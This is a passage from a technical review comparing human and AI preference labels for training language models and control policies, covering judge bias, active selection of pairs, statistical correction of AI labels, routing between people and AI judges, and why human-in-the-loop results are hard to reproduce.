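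### When the prompts and responses change too

Comparisons of whole datasets are more common, and their results often favour AI labels. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. The table shows the average scores for seven of those datasets.

| Dataset | Label source | Pairs | Average score |
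|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Users | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data generally works best. This is a fair summary of the datasets then available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. HH-RLHF contains simple prompts and responses from a few relatively weak models, while UltraFeedback has more varied prompts and includes responses from GPT-4. The most similar pair of datasets in the table comes from AlpacaFarm, which collected both human and GPT-4 labels. Their scores differ by only 0.7 points, and the GPT-4 set is twice as large.

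The study also compared two ways of obtaining GPT-4 labels within UltraFeedback. Averaging GPT-4's ratings of separate aspects led to a score of 61.0, and using its single overall rating led to 60.3. How researchers question a judge can therefore matter about as much as the choice between human and GPT-4 labels did in AlpacaFarm.

In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while an AI-labelled pair costs about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. An AI judge compared each model's responses with reference responses from a test set.

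At every budget up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well as every human dataset. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and spending more could make a model worse. At $1,000, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

The researchers also tried 10,000 human-labelled pairs, at an estimated cost of $13,000. With that many pairs, HelpSteer3-Preference produced better results on helpfulness than any amount of AI data tested for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched AI data. For example, the best win rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 59% with human data and 72% with AI data.

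These results are useful to someone with a few hundred dollars to spend, but they don't show that an AI label is as good as a human one. In the helpfulness comparison, two models did better with 10,000 human-labelled pairs than with 98,000 AI-labelled pairs, so each human-labelled pair may have been more useful. But the responses in the two datasets came from different models, and imitating better responses would help whatever the labels were. In the summary comparison, this difference may instead favour the AI-labelled data, because the human-labelled summaries date from 2020.

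Shi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. In one version of their comparison, the model being trained wrote all the responses to both WildFeedback and UltraFeedback prompts. This removed any advantage from a stronger writer or from responses closer to the model's own. Models trained on WildFeedback won 48% to 50% of comparisons and lost 34% to 40%. But the prompts still differed, and the test prompts came from the same collection of chats as WildFeedback.

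The choice of responses to compare can have a large effect even when the prompts stay the same. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses from 30 models and varied only the rule for choosing which two to compare. The best rules, which selected pairs with a large expected difference in quality, matched or beat standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Researchers who change both the source of the labels and the response pairs could easily mistake an effect of the pairs for a difference between human and AI labels.

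| Comparison | Same prompts? | Same responses? | Who judged the trained models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | People |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* | Yes | Yes | An AI judge, with a small check by people |
| Ivison and colleagues, across datasets | No | No | Benchmarks, some with an AI judge |
| Banerjee and colleagues | No | No | An AI judge |
| Shi and colleagues, own-response version | No | No, but the model in training wrote both sets | An AI judge |
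| Melikidze and colleagues | Yes | No | Benchmarks, some with an AI judge |

Only the first two comparisons isolate the labels, and only the first relies mainly on human raters.

### When an AI judge also marks the test

In control tasks, a test based on the task reward favours scripted labels. An AI judge creates a similar problem for language models. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A model trained on its labels learns to write longer responses. If the same judge then compares this model with one that writes shorter responses, the trained model wins 60% of the time, even if people find the two equally good.

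Testing with a different judge from the one that labelled the training data helps only if the two have different biases. Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen-3-32B to label the training data and gpt-oss-20b to score the test, so neither model graded a system trained on its own labels. But both may rate long or neatly formatted responses more highly. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the user feedback, write the preferred responses in one version of the data, and score the test, so their results are more exposed to shared bias.

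Several teams have checked their judges against people. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the authors each judged 50 test comparisons per task:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The AI judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The AI judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by about 12 percentage points. A judge with 75% agreement could also still be biased for or against all the models trained on AI data. To rule that out, the researchers would need to check whether the gap between human-data and AI-data models is the same when people compare them as when the judge does.

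In the human evaluation for *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, people and the AI judge agreed on the direction of all six comparisons, though the sample was small. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

Cui and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone by comparing its choices with those in four human-labelled datasets. It matched 65% to 68% of the human choices. This is less impressive than the scores of chatbots trained on such data might suggest, but it may be close to the highest achievable agreement on some of these datasets. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 63% between human annotators on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data.

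### Differing values and expert knowledge

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in human-labelled datasets and found that most had causes other than noise, such as an unclear request or different tastes in style. If someone asks for "a short explanation of inflation", one annotator may want two sentences and another may want a paragraph with an example. Low agreement between people is often treated as noise that a consistent AI judge would remove, but a judge that always picks the two-sentence answer has chosen one group's taste over the other's.

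A human-labelled dataset can lose the same information if its filter removes minority opinions, as the HelpSteer3-Preference filter does. MultiPref keeps every label, which lets later users at least see where people differed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on mental health, cites a review that found that most major papers on learning from human feedback don't report agreement statistics.

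Specialist subjects are another reason to use human labels. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for responses in other languages. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a language model playing a specialist compares with a real one. Specialists may also work better with help, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports larger gains when human annotators could use search engines and AI models. Labels made with AI help are harder to classify as human or AI.

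A standard benchmark may not detect what specialist labellers add. The programmers who labelled code for HelpSteer3-Preference considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on a benchmark that measures only correctness, barely better than guessing. The result shows that these labels are a poor way to teach correctness, but it provides little evidence about whether they would help a model write readable code.

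### Labels from users

Users know what they wanted from a response, which a paid annotator or an AI judge has to guess. Services such as ChatGPT sometimes show a user two responses and have the user pick the better one. In Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a question, see answers from two models and vote on which is better.

In Ivison and colleagues' study, training on the 2024 Arena votes raised the score for following instructions from 44.2 to 50.7 but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which accounted for the whole drop in the average score. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. The votes may have accurately recorded what those users wanted and still have been unsuitable as the only guide for a public chatbot.

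In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a Reddit comment counts as better than another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Banerjee and colleagues point out that these scores reflect humour, visibility and community habits as well as quality. In their tests, all three models performed worse after training on this dataset than before.

WildFeedback builds preference pairs from comments that users make during ordinary conversations. GPT-4 searched 148,715 conversations for expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as "thank you" or "revise it", and found them in about 13% of the conversations. It then summarised what each user wanted. For example, if a user complained that an answer was too elementary, that answer became the rejected response, and GPT-4 wrote a more advanced one as the preferred response.

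The user in this example never saw the preferred response, so the label is partly an AI prediction of what would have satisfied them. The sample is also skewed towards complaints, with dissatisfaction appearing in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. It leaves out people who left without commenting.

Another difficulty is that users have no particular reason to answer carefully. Cai and Li propose showing them responses from a strong model and a weak one, because an attentive user should choose the strong model more often. If the average person prefers the strong model's response with probability μ, and a user pays attention to a share η of the questions and guesses on the rest, the chance that this user picks the strong model is

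$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose μ, the probability that an attentive user chooses the strong model, is 0.98. A user who pays attention to 98% of the questions will choose the strong model about 97% of the time (48 or 49 times in 50 comparisons). A user who pays attention to only 20% of them will choose it about 60% of the time (30 times in 50). The program estimates η, the share of questions each user pays attention to, and keeps the labels of those who seem most attentive. If the two models are equally good, μ is 0.5 and the method can't distinguish attentive users from inattentive ones.

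In four tests with simulated users, keeping the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Cai and Li generated the users' choices with a reward model and random guesses, so the users behaved exactly as the formula assumes. If a real person consistently preferred the weaker model's shorter answers, the filter would classify them as careless and remove their labels from the dataset.

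### What laboratories use

Laboratories publish little about their current mix of human and AI labels, and Lambert describes the exact balance in the latest models as unknown. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. Even so, Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although they had access to the strongest models.

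The developers that have described their methods use quite different combinations of human and AI labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used AI labels based on written principles to teach harmlessness, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Lambert says that Anthropic uses this method for its Claude models, but does not give the current proportions of human and AI labels. He says in the same chapter that NVIDIA, which produced HelpSteer3-Preference, combines human labels with AI feedback for its Nemotron models.

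Some recent open models are trained on preference pairs that no judge has compared. Melikidze and colleagues describe a method, used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, that pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and automatically marks the large model's response as better. In their tests, this worked well with DPO but not with other training methods. The method assumes that the larger model gives the better answer to every prompt, which nobody checks for individual pairs.

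## Spending a labelling budget across people and AI models

At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, $2,000 buys about 1,500 human labels, 200,000 AI labels, or a mix of the two. How well a mix works depends on which pairs people label and how the project uses their answers.

### Choosing the pairs that people label

If people label only ten or twenty pairs, the choice of pairs matters, because some improve the reward model much more than others. The usual way to find the most useful pairs is ensemble disagreement, introduced earlier, which picks the pairs that split a group of reward models most evenly. The split can be scored as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of models that prefer a given item in the pair. With seven models, the score is 0.245 for a 4–3 split and 0.122 for a 6–1 split. It is zero when all seven agree, and a label for such a pair would probably confirm what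 they already predict.

This rule counts votes and ignores confidence. Suppose half the models give segment A a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%. The votes split evenly, so disagreement is at its maximum, although all the models predict a near-tie. A second rule, expected information gain, separates this case from a real conflict:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

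Here p_m is the probability model *m* gives to A winning, p̄ is the average over all M models, and H is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. For the near-tie, the gain is almost zero. If half the models give A a 95% chance and half give it 5%, the gain is 1 − 0.286, or 0.71 bits.

Shin and colleagues compared both rules with random choice, using scripted labels and three seeds. In the smaller maze, they started with five random pairs and added one chosen pair in each of five rounds. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the task reward scores 100.

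| Dataset | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| half-cheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Traffic merging, random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

According to the paper's discussion, choosing by disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but it scored 21 points lower than random choice on the traffic task. The kitchen scores deserve little weight because the reward affected results on that dataset for only one of the four algorithms tested.

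Training several reward models takes extra computation, so the team also tried dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. In the larger maze, choosing pairs by how much these predictions disagreed scored 52.6, well below choosing pairs at random.

The two tests with human labels described earlier gave mixed results. Selecting by disagreement came out about 20 points ahead in Yuan and colleagues' hopper test, but it did no better than the best random choices in the six-person pilot study.

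Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models share. If every model scores a fast, stumbling hop too highly, their vote on such a pair is unanimous, so the pair is never sent to a person for labelling.

### Pairs that affect the policy

A pair can be uncertain but irrelevant to finding a good policy. Yang and colleagues give an example with four actions. Two lead to a dead end and have very uncertain rewards, while the other two lead to states with a high return. Selecting pairs by disagreement would choose the first two for comparison, although a good policy would never take either.

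Their method, OPRIDE, therefore looks for disagreement about long-term value. It trains several reward models, trains a value estimate V for each, and picks the two segments τ¹ and τ² that maximise

$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau^1) - V_j(\tau^1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau^2) - V_j(\tau^2)\big)\right|$$

where *i* and *j* are two of the value estimates. Suppose the first estimate puts the segments at 10 and 4, and the second puts them at 5 and 7. The result is (10 − 5) − (4 − 7), or 8, because one estimate favours τ¹ by 6 and the other favours τ² by 2. If both favoured τ¹ by 6, the result would be 0, however far apart their absolute values were.

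With ten labels per task and five seeds, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, while choosing pairs by reward disagreement averaged 30.4. On AntMaze, the averages were 56.8 and 27.1. The main experiments used scripted labels.

OPRIDE also uses the lower discount factor described earlier, so these gaps can't be credited to its choice of pairs alone. A separate test on seven tasks isolated that choice by using the lower discount factor with every selection rule. Random pairs averaged 58.1, disagreement pairs 56.8 and OPRIDE's pairs 83.5. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for about 70% of OPRIDE's lead over disagreement pairs.

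The same paper includes results for training with every reward set to zero. Across the seven tasks in that test, this averaged 36.7, compared with 12.2 for ten labels chosen by disagreement and 60.2 for OPRIDE. Training on the ten labels chosen by disagreement was therefore worse than using no labels, probably because the algorithm followed a reward model that was wrong about most of the data.

A few more labels can protect against poor performance and take little time to collect. On a hammering task, OPRIDE scored 50.3 with 10 labels, 75.9 with 20 and 79.1 with 30, then hardly improved up to 100. Even at a minute per label, going from 10 to 30 takes 20 minutes of a person's time. Waiting may be the larger inconvenience, since OPRIDE retrains its networks after every answer.

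### Ranking a small set of items

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) adapted the Swiss tournament used in chess, where each round pairs players with similar scores. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, also uses *p*(1 − *p*), but here *p* is the predicted chance that one item beats the other, so the program picks the pairs whose predicted chances are closest to even.

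A simulation tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 items, each with an invented true value. A formula produced the answers, including ties, which were most common between items of similar value. Success meant a high correlation between the estimated and true values. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Choosing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley–Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to do better. Comparing every item with every other and counting wins clearly overtook Swiss InfoGain only after 15,000 comparisons.

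The result is more relevant to ranking a short list, such as 100 finished policies, than to training a reward model. At 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears 50 times, whereas a labeller of robot clips may see each clip once. A reward model also has to score behaviour that nobody compared, and closely matched pairs may not be the best training data for that. In Melikidze and colleagues' language-model experiments, the best pairs had a large expected difference in quality. The simulation also involved no people, and real labellers might answer carelessly when given many closely matched pairs in a row.

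### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A project can also have AI models label everything, then use a few human labels to measure and remove the models' bias. The idea comes from survey statistics.

Suppose AI judges compare answers from two models, A and B, and prefer A in 62% of 50,000 pairs. People label a random 1,000 of those pairs. In this sample, the AI judges prefer A in 61% of pairs and people prefer it in 54%, so the judges' rate is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from the 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

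The 1,000 human labels alone would have given 54%, so the benefit is mainly in precision. Let *d* be the share of the 1,000 pairs on which people and AI disagree. The variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{d - 0.07^2}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{50{,}000}$$

| Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.58 points | 1,000 |
| Corrected, 20% disagreement | 1.41 points | about 1,240 |
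| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 1.00 point | about 2,490 |

The first term is much larger than the second, so adding AI labels barely helps, and a better judge would help far more. At 20% disagreement, the correction has the same effect as having 1.24 times as many human labels when there are 50,000 AI labels, and 1.27 times as many when there are 500,000.

Above about 25% disagreement, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone. Several of the judges in the previous section disagreed with people at least that often. Giving the AI labels less weight partly fixes this. In the example with 20% disagreement, a weight of 0.6 gives an estimate of 54.6%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 1.54 times as many human labels alone.

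The correction assumes that the human labels are correct. If the 1,000 labels come from a group that favours A by 5 points more than the intended users do, the corrected estimate will be 5 points too high, and adding more AI labels won't reveal the error. The pairs labelled by people must also resemble the 50,000 labelled by the AI judges. Suppose people labelled short answers, on which the judges overstate the preference for A by 7 points, but most of the 50,000 pairs contain long answers, on which the judges overstate it by 12 points. The corrected figure would still be 55%, when it should be about 50%.

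### Using the correction in training

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same subtraction to DPO, in a method called DB-DPO. An AI judge labels all the pairs, including the *n* that people have labelled, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\right]$$

L_AI is the ordinary DPO loss on the AI-labelled data, and ℓ_i is the loss for one human-labelled pair under the label in brackets. The bracketed difference is zero if the person and the judge agree, and otherwise equals the policy's current gap in favour of the person's choice. In the hopper example, a gap of 1 gave losses of 0.313 and 1.313, which differ by exactly 1. Minimising L therefore widens the gap in the direction the person chose.

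The weight w_i adjusts for the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses coming from different sources. If the model behind the AI-labelled data is twice as likely to generate the first response as the source of the human-labelled data, and 1.5 times as likely to generate the second, the pair gets a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

The method's mathematical guarantee depends on several assumptions. The human-labelled and AI-labelled prompts must come from the same distribution, and people's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any response that could appear in the AI-labelled data must have some chance of appearing in the human-labelled data, because weighting cannot make up for kinds of response that people never saw. The human labels must also be independent, which is doubtful when each person labels many pairs.

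Under these and some technical conditions, the policy's loss of reward, compared with the ideal policy, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\left(\frac{v}{N}\right)^{1/4} + \left(\frac{v\nu}{n}\right)^{1/4} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

N is the number of AI labels, ν is the rate of disagreement between people and the judge, and *v* is a measure of the model's complexity. The last term is the error from estimating the weights. Halving the disagreement rate shrinks the middle term as much as doubling the number of human labels, as in the invented example. The bound is not useful for predicting the size of the loss, because ε is a lower limit on the probability of any response, and a particular long text has an extremely small probability.

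The experiments used no new human labels. A sentiment model or Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied "target" labels in place of human ones for 20% of the data. The researchers deliberately biased the cheaper AI judges towards the first answer, longer summaries, or text that the judge would be likely to write. These judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. The table shows win rates in percent, measured against the starting model's continuations for sentiment and against reference texts for the other responses.

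| Task and test judge | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, sentiment model | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training with target labels for every pair. The GPT judge was not used to produce the training data, so its rows are the better test of a general improvement. Each figure comes from one training run, and the 1.6-point gain in the last row is within the margin of error.

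The summary task also shows how many labels the correction might save. When judged by Haiku, DB-DPO scored 73.4 with target labels for 10% of the pairs, slightly more than the 72.5 ordinary DPO scored with labels for 30%. When judged by GPT, the two were about equal. With labels for 5% of the pairs, the correction added 2.4 points when judged by Haiku and only 0.4 when judged by GPT.

The main comparisons don't include a model trained on the 20% of target labels alone. That omission matters because the judges disagreed with the targets on about a third of pairs. In the invented example, AI labels with that much disagreement made the corrected estimate worse than using no AI labels. That result may not carry over from estimating a percentage to training a policy, but the experiments don't show that the biased labels were worth including.

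A second method in the same paper, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the reference model's. It generates new responses at every training step, so it doesn't suit a fixed dataset. Its strongest guarantee is that no standard estimator can be more precise given the same large samples, but this applies only to evaluating a finished policy.

### Using human labels to guide AI judges

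*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a larger project in which people's labels serve as examples for AI judges and as a test for the reward model. The team at the company Skywork AI collected 40 million existing preference pairs for language models from public sources, most of them with AI-written text, and set out to find and repair the bad labels. The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

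1. AI models describe each pair, with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and a guideline for judging it.
2. People label some of the pairs, using the descriptions, search engines and AI assistants. These are the "gold" labels.
3. A reward model trains on AI-made "silver" labels and is tested on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, a program looks for similar unlabelled pairs. It retrieves eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confidently it was right. At a confidence of 0.6 it retrieves four, and at 0.9 only one.
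5. Several AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as worked examples. Their combined answers become new silver labels.

The second stage needed no human labellers. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone. A pair could keep its original label without further work if the label matched this model's prediction and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This stage brought the total to 26 million pairs.

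An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the score to 88.6. On a private set of human judgements, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

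According to the paper, people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the true number may be much lower. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

To isolate the effect of the human labels, the team repeated the eight rounds with AI judges and a reward model but no human guidance. The reward model started at about 71, and its average benchmark scores after the eighth round were as follows:

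| Who checked the labels | Bad pairs removed | Bad pairs kept with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72.2 (nothing removed) | – |
| AI models alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| AI models and people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the team removed bad pairs and 8.5 when it reversed their labels. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, and the AI models alone may have been too unreliable to identify wrong labels. In a separate check of the second stage, people agreed with 92% of the reversals made with the two human-guided reward models, but only 60% of those made with two older reward models.

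People's contribution depended heavily on their tools. In a test on the first round, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, which is too small a gain to be meaningful because scores differed by up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs used in this test. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. The human part of this system is therefore people working with AI, and the results give little support for paying people to judge unaided.

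The AI judges dated from 2024 and 2025, and the team could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models at full scale. Newer judges might narrow the gap. The method also spreads the annotators' mistakes, because their labels guide the judges, select the reward model and filter the rest of the data. Annotators followed a set guideline for each pair and prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs. The team acknowledges that this may miss minority preferences.

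For a smaller project, the paper suggests prices of $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver label and $0.01 for an automatic check. Its $50,000 plan includes 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and millions of automatic checks, but the labels alone would use the whole budget. At the same prices, $50,000 would cover 50,000 gold labels, 200,000 silver labels and 1.5 million checks.

### Sending each pair to a person or an AI model

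Before anyone labels the pairs, a routing program predicts which ones need a person and sends the rest to an AI judge. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mixture of human and AI labels, then chooses the mixture with the highest predicted performance. A simpler rule is to send people the pairs on which the AI judge is least confident. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar method for control tasks.

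Suppose an AI judge is confident about 7,000 of 10,000 pairs and labels 95% of them correctly, but labels only 60% of the other 3,000 correctly. People label 90% of the pairs in both groups correctly. With AI labels alone, 84.5% of the labels would be correct. Sending 3,000 random pairs to people would raise that to about 86%, while sending the 3,000 uncertain pairs would raise it to 93.5% at the same cost.

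The gain disappears if the judge's confidence has little to do with its accuracy, or if people find the same pairs just as hard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* has evidence on the second condition. AI judges without human guidance matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched them on 81% and 76%. Using unaided human labels instead of AI ones raised agreement by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones, which suggests sending people the subjective pairs first. The Skywork team did the opposite, partly because many subjective pairs had no clear answer. These percentages may favour labels made with AI tools, because annotators used such tools to make the gold labels.

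Like ensemble disagreement, routing misses confident errors. In the invented example, the judge mislabels 350 pairs with high confidence, so no person reviews them.

It also interferes with statistical correction, because the pairs that people label are no longer a random sample. The judge's error rate on uncertain pairs is a poor guide to its error rate on confident ones. A project can avoid this by also sending people a random 5% of the confident pairs (350 in this example) and counting each of them 20 times when it estimates the judge's bias.

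## Why human-in-the-loop results are hard to repeat

Another team trying to repeat a result that depends on human labels may want to repeat the label collection, the training, or the human evaluation of the finished policy. Any one of these can fail to repeat, because new labellers may choose differently, the same labels may produce a different policy under other settings, and new judges may prefer a different policy. When two studies disagree, readers can rarely tell from the published scores which part is responsible.

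### One dataset, opposite results

Kim et al. and Yuan et al. both trained IQL on hopper-medium-replay with rewards learned from human labels, and each compared a small network with a transformer as the reward model. The table shows normalised scores with standard deviations.

| Source of the reward | Kim and colleagues, 8 runs | Yuan and colleagues, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, small network | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 87.1 ± 6.1 |
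| Human labels, transformer | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| Scripted labels, small network | 62.8 ± 9.4 | 70.1 ± 14.3 |
| Scripted labels, transformer | 94.2 ± 6.1 | 64.4 ± 21.5 (probably about 59) |
| Task reward | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 97.4 ± 6.4 |

With human labels, the transformer won by 73 points in one study and lost by 64 in the other. The studies differed in at least seven ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
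|---|---|---|
| Labellers | The authors | Crowd workers |
| Labelled pairs | 500 | 2,000 |
| Clip length | 100 steps | 200 steps |
| Small network | Two layers, no limit on its scores | Three layers, three copies, scores between −1 and 1 |
| Transformer training | 256 examples at a time | 64 examples at a time |
| IQL code | A public release of IQL | CORL, a library of offline algorithms |
| Runs | 8 | 3 |

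Chance differences between runs are an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues' small network had a mean score of 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. One run near 90 and seven near 0 would give those figures, so the network seems to have worked in one of eight runs. If its true success rate were one in eight, three successes in a row would happen about once in 500 tries. The transformer's low score in the other study has a standard deviation of only 0.8, so all three runs had similarly low scores.

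With scripted labels, the two small networks scored within eight points of each other. Kim and colleagues' small network could therefore learn the task under their settings, and its problem had something to do with the human labels. The number of labels doesn't explain it, because 500 scripted labels were enough. In Yuan and colleagues' test of ways to choose pairs, a small network scored 42.75 with 100 crowd labels on random pairs.

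The transformers scored about 30 points apart even with scripted labels, which can't differ in skill or taste. Something other than the labelers must have contributed, such as the clip length or the training code. The scores with the task reward, which involve no labels, also differ by 14 points.

The scale of the rewards is one setting that could affect results. IQL imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(β(Q − V)), so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying β by ten. Kim and colleagues rescale the learned rewards so that the best and worst recorded runs always differ by the same amount. Two reward models that rank behaviour identically could still lead to different policies if only one team rescaled the rewards.

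None of this identifies the cause, because each study changed several things at once. A third team could find out more by training both reward models on both label sets with both versions of the code. Kim and colleagues report that an IQL run takes about an hour on one graphics card, so eight runs of each combination, 64 in total, would take about three days. To separate the effect of who labelled the pairs from the effect of how many were labelled, the team could also train on 500 of the crowd's 2,000 pairs.

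The conflict is mostly confined to this dataset. On the other three hopper and walker datasets that both teams used, the transformer was slightly ahead in both studies, by four points in Kim and colleagues' and two in Yuan and colleagues'. On the four AntMaze datasets they share, the transformers scored almost the same, averaging 49 in the first study and 51 in the second, while the small networks averaged 20 and 52. Despite the bug in AntMaze, this suggests that the transformer's performance there was repeatable but the small network's failure was not. A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is, and other teams rarely have a reason to check it.

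### What a shared label set fixes

In their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) warned that feedback can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions, and concluded that researchers need to control these factors carefully. They gave the example of a trainer whose feedback depends on how well the system is already doing. Such a trainer praises a clumsy first step early on and ignores the same step later, so repeating the session with a better starting policy would produce different feedback.

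Teams that train on the same published labels avoid this variation. They can compare learning methods without differences in labellers' care affecting the results, and the second team doesn't have to pay for labels. Researchers have used Kim and colleagues' labels this way several times. When Rajaram and colleagues trained the same type of transformer reward model on them, it scored 74.5 on hopper-medium-replay, ten points below the original result but far above the 22.7 in Yuan and colleagues' study. So the transformer's good result holds up, at least roughly, when another team starts from the original labels.

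A fixed set only has labels for pairs that people have already compared, though. The later version of hopper-medium-replay that both teams used contains about 402,000 steps, enough for about 2,000 non-overlapping clips of 200 steps, which can form about 2 million pairs. Yuan and colleagues' 2,000 labels cover 0.1% of them. A method that chooses its own pairs will nearly always select one that nobody has labelled. Researchers then have to restrict the method to the labelled pairs, use a scripted teacher, or collect new labels from people, as Yuan and colleagues did with crowdworkers when they compared ways of choosing pairs.

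A fixed set of labels also can't show whether everyone would have agreed with a given label or only just over half. Suppose three in four people prefer the left hop in a pair. If two teams each ask one person, their labels will differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), although nobody has made a mistake. If each team takes the majority of three people, the labels will still differ 26% of the time.

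Methods may also gradually adapt to one set of labels. If ten teams tune their algorithms on the same 500 labels and publish the settings that score best, some of the improvement will come from fitting the habits of a few labellers.

Relabelling part of the set would show how serious these problems are. New labellers could judge 200 of the 500 hopper pairs in a little over half an hour, at ten seconds per pair. If they matched the stored label on 75% of the pairs, the true agreement rate would probably lie between 69% and 81%, a range narrow enough to distinguish a set that most people would endorse from one that reflects its authors' views.

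### Who the people are

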